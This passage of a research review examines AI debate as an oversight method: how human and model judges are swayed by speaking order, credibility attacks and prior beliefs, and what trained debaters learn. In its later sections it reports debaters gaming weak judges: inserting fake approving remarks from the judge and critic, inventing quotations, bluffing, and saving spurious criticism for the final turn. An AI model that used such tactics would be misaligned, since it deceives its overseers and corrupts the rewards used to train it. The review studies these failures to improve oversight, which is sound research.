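If order alone caused this, it mattered more than any of the four techniques. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with the true side first in two stories and second in the other two, so a difference between the stories could look like an effect of order. The table shows accuracy among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed, alongside votes from readers of the full stories on a mystery website.

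| Story | True side spoke | Judges correct | Readers' guilty votes, culprit and innocent suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 1,463 and 289 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 1,040 and 913 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 1,161 and 190 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 830 and 594 |

The website's readers didn't find the last two stories harder. They identified the trophy thief at least as clearly as the culprit in the quarterback story, yet the debate judges did much worse on the trophy story. This makes a real order effect more plausible but doesn't prove one, because a debate leaves out most of the story, and the arguments for the innocent suspect may have been better in two of the four cases. Running every story in both orders would settle whether order matters.

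The preference also isn't universal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that its model judge favored the second debater.

When both sides write at the same time, as in the later physics debates, neither has the advantage of replying to the other, but the judge still has to read one of them first. A developer could randomize the reading order so that it favored neither answer on average. The order would still add noise to the reward, since an honest debater would lose some debates just because the judge read its speech second.

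### Noticing the technique

After giving a verdict, each judge said whether either side had argued in a biased way. In the altered debates, 55% of judges reported bias, but so did 49% in the plain debates, where neither side used a technique. Only 88 of the 297 judges of altered debates correctly identified the side that had used one. Of these 88, 48% ruled for that side, compared with 63% of the other 209.

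Liu and colleagues suggest that judges may discount an argument when they recognize the technique it uses. This is plausible, but the judges were asked the question after they had reached a verdict. A judge who had already decided against a debater may have been more willing to call that debater biased, which would produce the same pattern.

Correctly naming the side that used a technique also didn't make judges more accurate. Judges who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. This fits the formula used earlier for fabricated sources. The researchers gave the techniques equally often to both sides, so spotting jargon didn't help the judge work out who took the necklace.

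The same would be true if the opponent had pointed out the jargon. The charge "My opponent is hiding behind technical language" could be accurate and still be no reason to acquit the colonel.

Confidence and experience didn't protect judges either. Those who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time, whereas in Michael and colleagues' study of human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. In the detective study, people who said they knew the technique well were as likely as others to side with the debater who used it.

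The written explanations give one more hopeful result, which is easy to misread. Judges who relied mainly on "physical evidence" were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The phrase refers to evidence about the suspects, such as the dents in the carpet, and not to anything the debaters did. The categories for behaviour and for motive or character also concern the suspects. (One judge, a self-described reserved person, identified with the demeanor of a railway porter and so cleared the thief.)

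Most of the advantage came from *The Diamond Necklace*, where judges who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases and the others were right in 4 of 16. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Across the altered debates, judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the debater using the technique 69% of the time. Liu and colleagues propose checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding, but they haven't tested any.

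### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the detective study had no reason to care whether Fiona or the colonel was guilty. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong views. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. These judges assessed specific claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks do.

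Each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Then either two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim for three rounds, or one copy acted as a consultant. Judges could question the models, which had relevant sources to cite. Finally, the judges answered again.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% and 71% | 63% and 56% |
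| Skeptical | 62% and 69% | 59% and 64% |
| All | 63% and 70% | 61% and 60% |

Debate finished ten points ahead of consultancy, partly because consultants made mainstream judges less accurate. The gain over the judges' own first answers, about seven points for both mainstream judges and skeptics, is a better measure of debate's effect. Among skeptics, debate's lead over consultancy was only 4.7 points and not significant. The researchers suggest that debate may especially help people with mainstream beliefs, but their direct test of whether the two groups differed was also not significant (p = 0.13).

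Debate helped most when judges already had the right answer. When a mainstream judge began with the correct answer and a consultant argued against it, the judge ended with the correct answer in only 40% of cases. Across all sessions, mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. Judges are apparently much less likely to abandon a correct answer when an opposing debater defends it.

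Debate helped less when judges were confidently wrong. Of the judges who began with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence, a third switched after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, though the difference could be due to chance. An honest debater facing such a judge would therefore usually have lost, and in training the reward would have gone to the opponent. Of the judges who began with a wrong answer and no more than 40% confidence, about 62% switched after a debate.

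The study shows less about strong beliefs than its design suggests. Mainstream and skeptical judges began with almost the same accuracy, so a judge's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether they would get a particular claim right. A harder test would use claims that one group almost always gets wrong because the truth conflicts with its beliefs.

Debate also improved calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debates and considerably worse after consultancies. In both formats, judges were especially overconfident when their confidence was above 80%.

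Rahman and colleagues also had two models classify the debaters' methods of persuasion. Presenting conflicting evidence was the most common, appearing in about two-thirds of debates, while appeals to empathy, personal stories and attempts to build rapport were rare. The main results include no figure for attacks on the other debater. As in the study of presidential debates, the debating models were following prompts and hadn't been trained to win.

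The researchers then replaced the human judges with models. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, close to the human judges' 70.1%. When they gave it the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant, its accuracy rose to 78.5% if the debaters knew about this persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another company, scored 70.7% without a persona. The researchers also checked that the method carried over to climate claims, but only with model judges.

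These judges were more accurate, but they agreed with the human judges on 66% of debated claims. Two judges who are right about 78% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% even if they made their mistakes independently, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that these judges imitated people well. GPT-4o was both debater and judge, so the usual gap in ability between the two was missing, and it may have learned many of the answers in training. Developers who want to know how skeptical people will react to a debate would still need to ask them.

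### Judges who know that the model is usually right

A judge can also have a prior belief about the AI system itself. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) studies people who can see a model's answer and know that it is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Two biases matter here. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes.

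Most debate experiments can't detect this kind of deference, because their consultants are right only half the time. In practice, people will mostly supervise models they have good reason to trust, so it will be hard to improve on simple deference.

In the first of the two studies, 192 people answered questions that were difficult without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 gets 75% of them right when asked directly. Participants stated probabilities before and after talking to the model. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both possible answers, a simple form of debate in which neither side replies to the other. The idea came from older research, which found that people become less biased when they explicitly consider the opposite possibility.

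Reading both arguments made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong but gave them no overall advantage. The model's high accuracy helps explain why. When the model is right three times out of four, a hypothetical 15-point gain on the questions it gets wrong would be cancelled by a 5-point loss on the questions it gets right. A protocol that makes people doubt the model will make them more accurate when the model is wrong and less accurate when it is right, unless the protocol also helps them recognize when the model is wrong.

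In the second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Any protocol that lets the judge look up facts risks the same effect, because the judge may mostly look for confirmation.

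Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. They found that the people's prior knowledge probably explained part of this success. A person could answer the questions they knew and defer to the model on the rest, without detecting any flaw in its reasoning. That strategy will stop helping once models know everything their supervisors know.

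For debate, the simplest precaution is to hide which answer the model gave first. If the judge knows that the model originally said Alaska and is right 75% of the time, Bob starts the debate with odds of three to one against him, even if both debaters are copies of that model. Recchia and colleagues say the ideal judge starts out neutral and doesn't know which side the model favors. They doubt this will always be possible, because supervisors may have to see the output they are evaluating, or may be able to guess it.

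Someone who only wants the best answer should still use the model's record. But a judge whose verdict trains the model has a reason to ignore that record, as is also the case when debaters differ in reliability.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies varied what debaters said about each other. A short literature search in October 2026 found no debate experiment that varied credibility attacks while keeping the evidence the same, although a longer search might find one.

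The closest work comes from outside AI debate. The foot-powder experiments by Barnes and colleagues isolated the effect of an attack well, but they weren't debates, and the scientist never responded to the attack.

The review *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments on a subtler kind of attack, in which the speaker disguises abuse as a reasonable question about somebody's authority. Participants read short dialogues and rated on a seven-point scale how reasonable the attacker's contribution was. Such ratings can measure whether people recognize an unfair attack but not whether it changes their beliefs about the claim, since a judge may disapprove of a remark and still be swayed by it.

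Another series of experiments changed the tone of an argument. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* compares hostile and neutral language in exchanges between a science denier and somebody rebutting them. Participants noticed that the hostile messages were less polite, but hostility made little difference to how well the rebuttals worked. This gives some reassurance that a debater's rudeness won't sway judges much. But a debater can also accuse an opponent politely of making things up, and the accusation matters if the judge believes it.

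The missing experiment could reuse much of the Brown design. Every judge would read the same facts and the same arguments about the necklace, and only one sentence would change. That sentence could be:

- a remark of equal length that repeats a fact about the party
- a general accusation, such as "my opponent makes things up"
- a claim that the opponent contradicted itself, which the transcript confirms
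- the same claim when the transcript shows no contradiction

To make the last two comparable, the researchers would have to change the opponent's earlier speech without changing any fact relevant to the theft. The honest debater would make the remark in half of the debates and the dishonest debater in the other half. The opponent would sometimes get to reply, which the Brown study didn't allow. The researchers could then compare the kinds of reply that Gajewska and colleagues counted, such as answering the accusation or returning it.

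Judges should give a probability that Fiona is guilty and a separate rating of how much they trust each debater. If the general accusation lowered trust but didn't change the probability, judges would be separating the debater's credibility from the question of guilt. If it changed the probability equally whether the honest or the dishonest debater made it, judges would be relying on the accusation instead of the evidence. The false claim of contradiction should count against the debater who made it. If it didn't, judges would not be checking the transcript.

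Such an experiment would need around 900 judges, each reading one debate, to measure three kinds of accusation as precisely as the Brown study measured its pooled effect. That study's pooled estimate came from about 300 judges of altered debates and was accurate to roughly six points either way. Only about 75 judges saw each technique, too few to establish its individual effect.

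## Model judges and debaters trained to win

The experiment sketched above would need about 900 people to test three kinds of accusation. Training a model takes far more verdicts than that experiment would collect, so developers would get most of them from another model. A model judge has no stake in who stole the necklace, and we might hope it would follow the disputed claim more closely than people do.

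### Ten discoveries, judged by people and by models

Carro and colleagues showed the same kind of debate to human judges and model judges. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in a pair, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Judges picked a statement before and after the debate. Roughly half of them started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed.

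People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% after a debate (p = .028) and fell slightly, from 51.25% to 48.75%, after a consultancy. The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.61% isn't high for a choice between two statements. The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after it. Random guessing would get about 46 right on average and could easily get 53. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its gain may be a recovery from an unlucky start.

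The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the improvement they measured was not statistically significant. Another group read a debate about one question, such as whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and then answered a different one, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. Accuracy was 50.56% before the debate and 58.43% after it (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The 95% interval for accuracy after the debate, 49% to 67%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

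Carro and colleagues point out that this group finished about as accurate as the one that answered the debated question. But the interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, which is too wide to rule out the loss of much of the benefit, so the data don't establish that the benefit transfers.

The results for models were mixed, although the paper's title says that weaker models don't correct their judgments through debate. These are the figures for several models that judged without any instructions about what to believe:

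| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Most of the models finished far ahead of the people, but they also started far ahead, probably because the facts were in their training data. A judge that already knows the answer can ignore the debate and still score well, so these figures aren't evidence that models follow an argument better than people do. They do show that arguments can badly mislead a small model like Gemma.

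To reduce the effect of prior knowledge, the researchers also told models to adopt a true or a false belief about each topic. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate reinforced both kinds of belief. Accuracy rose from 91.41% to 93.43% with a true belief and fell from 13.13% to 8.08% with a false one. A lone consultant weakened both, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with a false one. One possible reason is that in a debate, one side always argues for what the judge already believes.

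Some other models corrected false beliefs more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from 3.54% to 20.2%. Judges were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

Judges in groups were influenced by whether most of the other judges disagreed with them, which has nothing to do with the disputed claim. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Minority judges gave up right answers more often (25.8%) than they corrected wrong ones (17.7%). The pattern reversed in panels of seven that mixed models, where minority judges gave up 11.1% of right answers and corrected 27.8% of wrong ones. For people, the best method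 was a confidence-weighted vote without discussion, which raised the accuracy of group decisions from 45.83% to 65.28%.

The study also tried a hybrid protocol, in which a person read the debate and then discussed it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 over three turns, with each contribution limited to 50 words. The researchers assigned each model one of the two statements to defend, so the person's fellow judges were in effect two more debaters. People's accuracy rose from 50.48% to 54.29% after the debate and to 57.14% after the discussion, but neither increase was significant.

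Model judges had given mixed results before. The 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues covered mathematics, code, logic and questions with images. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate offered little improvement over letting the judge answer alone. It could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Quanta Magazine described that study and the one by Khan and colleagues as the first empirical evidence that debate between two language models helps a judge recognize the truth. That description fits the results on stories that only the debaters could read, but it overstates the other results.

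### Labelling answers for training

Advice to a judge affects one decision, while a label used as a training reward can affect many of the model's later answers. A judge that is right 90% of the time may be a very good adviser, but if its errors share a pattern, such as accepting any answer that sounds confident, training on its verdicts can teach the model to exploit that pattern.

Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning works, while the second only withholds a reward. In a zero-sum debate, however, rejecting a right answer also rewards the critic for a bad criticism.

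The experiments tested whether a weak judge can tell if a stronger model's answer is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, because a program can check both kinds of answer. One debater proposed an answer and defended it, and a critic chose whether to agree. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended the same answer without a critic. In another baseline, the judge saw the answer with no further defense.

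The main measure was macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for identifying right answers and wrong answers. Each score falls when the judge misses answers of that kind or mistakes others for them. A judge who accepts every answer therefore can't score well just because most of them are right. The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

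| Task | Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked the answer, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
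| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points but was still significant. For the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often. On the code problems, a second consultant didn't provide the same benefit, so the improvement came from the critic and not just from extra computing.

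In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. The judges also checked less after a critic had spoken and tended to summarize what the critic said, which makes a judge vulnerable to credibility attacks. If gpt-oss-20B doesn't test whether a program fails on the critic's example, a critic might persuade it just as well by calling the proposer careless. These critics hadn't learned to exploit this, and the judge's score didn't fall.

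We can't tell whether the critic's lack of an advantage or the judge's lack of checking mattered more, because there were only five pairs and both problems occurred in the same two. Elasky and colleagues also measured the labels without training a model on them, so the proposers and critics could not adapt to the judge.

### What debaters learn when they train

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) is an earlier study that did train debaters. It used two-answer questions about stories, and each debater had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges became more accurate, which was good news for debate because training to win could easily have made the debaters more misleading. But the stories again came from QuALITY, where debaters can win by finding the right passage, and the debaters couldn't choose their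 answers.

In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, Alice had to produce her own answers to mathematics problems like those in a school competition. The trained model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob, so she only had to convince the judge.

Without a critic, Alice earned more and more reward, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With Bob as critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The two-point gain from adding Bob is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their method overstates how certain that gain is. The stability matters more because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

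When Alice trained alone, she also began to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who was absent. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. In one published example, a secretary takes letters from the top of a pile, and Alice had to count the possible typing orders after lunch. She answered 128 and added remarks in which Bob found no flaws and the judge called it an easy win. The real judge accepted the answer, but the correct number is 704. Alice had overlooked that the last letter could arrive at different times.

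This trick reverses a credibility attack by giving the judge a reason to trust Alice that has nothing to do with letters. It also works on any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, they found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They attribute this to the judge's weaknesses being much the same across problems, while each problem needs different mathematics. The same reasoning suggests that training could easily teach a debater to make a general accusation, such as "my opponent makes things up", if the judge responds to it.

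With Bob present, Alice mostly stopped using these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which often convinced the judge. He also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, but this rarely won a majority of the votes. When allowed 150 words, he used more bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate.

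In one debate that Bob lost, a capable judge handled an accusation well. Alice had correctly found two values of *x* that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence, and had checked separately whether the first term could be zero. Bob accused her of contradicting herself about when her formula applied. The judge went back through her algebra, decided that Bob had misunderstood it, and ruled for Alice. The accusation was specific enough to check, so the judge examined the disputed answer.

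### Bluffs and accusations before a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied mainly on bluffing, routinely inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely saying that she had misread the problem, using bold text and capital letters for emphasis. The judge believed him easily, although it had been told to ignore persuasive language and warned that Bob would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

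An invented quotation is a false attack on conduct, and here it would be easy to stop. Alice's solution is in the transcript, so a program like the one Khan and colleagues used to check quotations from stories could compare Bob's quotations with it. The program couldn't determine whether Alice had misread the problem, but the judge could at least compare her solution with the question.

Adding a rebuttal by Alice made the weak judge's verdicts more accurate and led it to pay more attention to mathematical details. Its accuracy on the mathematics nearly matched the normal judge's without a rebuttal. But the rebuttals also used capital letters and accusatory language against Bob. The accusations may have helped by exposing his bluffs, or the mathematics that came with them may have helped instead. Kenton and colleagues didn't test the two separately, and write that these debating styles weren't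 what they had hoped for.

This is the closest available evidence that training can increase accusations against an opponent. It is suggestive because the bluffing became prominent when the judge was weak and Bob's reward depended on that judge. But the researchers described the behavior without counting it, so their account doesn't show how often debaters accused each other at the start of training or how often an accusation changed a verdict. Researchers could measure the first by classifying transcripts from successive stages of training, and the second by removing the accusations and having the judge decide the debates again.

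The results with the normal judge also suggest that training doesn't inevitably lead to accusations. Pointing out skipped steps worked well on that judge, so training rewarded Bob for continuing to discuss the mathematics.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Bob on solutions from a fixed model, using the correct answers to set his reward. He learned to recognize which solutions were right, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. If honest explanations have little effect on the judge, training does little to reward them, which may be why a critic would bluff instead.

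### Criticism saved for the last turn

Training can also affect when a critic attacks. According to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, critics learned to save their most valuable criticism for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. The post attributes this finding to a 2026 presentation by Lennie Wells and a colleague, who did their research at MATS, an AI safety mentoring programme.

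The training runs behind the presentation suggest a slightly different description. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to save its attack, first saying that a solution seemed correct and then condemning it in the last turn. Much of this late criticism was spurious, and a small model acting as judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues likewise report that the critic in this project exploited the judge with spurious critiques, even though the proposed solutions became more accurate. They think the mathematics problems were too easy for the models at the start, which may have made the results less realistic. The published runs used only one random seed, so the pattern may not be typical.

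Competitive policy debate deals with late attacks by forbidding new arguments in the final speeches and letting the side defending the proposal speak last. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky, one of the researchers behind the labelling experiments, proposed a similar limit on new arguments for AI debate. Each side would have to present its full case in its first speech, and could add an argument later only in direct response to something new.

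This rule would work well against a critic that begins by agreeing, since the objection in its last turn could have come in its first. But somebody has to decide which arguments are new, and a weak judge may do that badly too. The rule could also exclude a real flaw that an honest critic noticed late. This may be acceptable in training, because the critic would learn to raise its objections earlier, but a developer using a debate to make a decision would want to hear about the flaw.

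Simultaneous closing statements would keep the critic from reading the proposer's statement before writing its own. But Elasky noted that both sides could still save their best arguments for the end, when the other side could no longer respond. He suggested combining simultaneous statements with the rule against new arguments, which seems better than using either alone.

An added round lets the proposer answer, as Alice did in front of the weak judge, but it transfers the advantage of speaking last to her rather than removing it. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, her rebuttal had no benefit. Elasky and colleagues also found that removing rebuttals made almost no difference. In the pairs where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Their critics hadn't trained against the judge, so they hadn't learned a habit of bluffing that a rebuttal could expose.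 An extra round is therefore most promising when the critic has learned to mislead and the judge can't catch it alone. The recursion payments described earlier would let a debater add such a round when it was worth the payment.

None of these changes makes a spurious criticism less persuasive. If the judge still believes it after hearing Alice's answer, the critic will keep using it whether or not it comes last.

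### Agreeable debaters and aggressive personas

In the same comments, the former debating champion David Africa made the opposite complaint, that AI debaters tend to be too sycophantic and eager to agree, and struggle to argue in an impassioned, aggressive way. He gave this as his opinion and cited no experiments, though he said another researcher had mentioned the problem to him. Carro and colleagues had a similar concern, and required their debaters to keep to an assigned position because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same answer.

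Evidence from models that haven't trained as debaters gives this view some support. The critics in the labelling study erred mostly by endorsing wrong answers, and seldom by inventing objections to right ones. Gajewska and colleagues also found that models seldom answered a character attack with one of their own. A critic that misses an error out of politeness doesn't help the judge, but it can learn to look harder for errors without becoming aggressive.

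Africa also worried that training an aggressive persona might spread bad habits beyond the debate, that developers would have trouble choosing how to train it, and that a badly specified persona might learn to exploit the judge. He added that, anecdotally, many people become quite unpleasant after years of competitive debating. These concerns are plausible, but he offered no measurements to support them.

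The training study gives another reason to doubt that developers need such a persona. Kenton and colleagues prompted some versions of Bob to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and others to find the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, both behaved in the same adversarial way, because Bob's reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer.

One model plays both Alice and Bob, so Bob's habits could still affect Alice. In the runs with the weak judge, Alice didn't start bluffing in her solutions when Bob bluffed in his critiques, but her rebuttals became accusatory. Africa's concern about bad habits is mainly about how the model behaves outside debates, and the researchers didn't report whether that changed.

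Using a well-behaved critic and never training it may not avoid the problem. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than training Alice alone.
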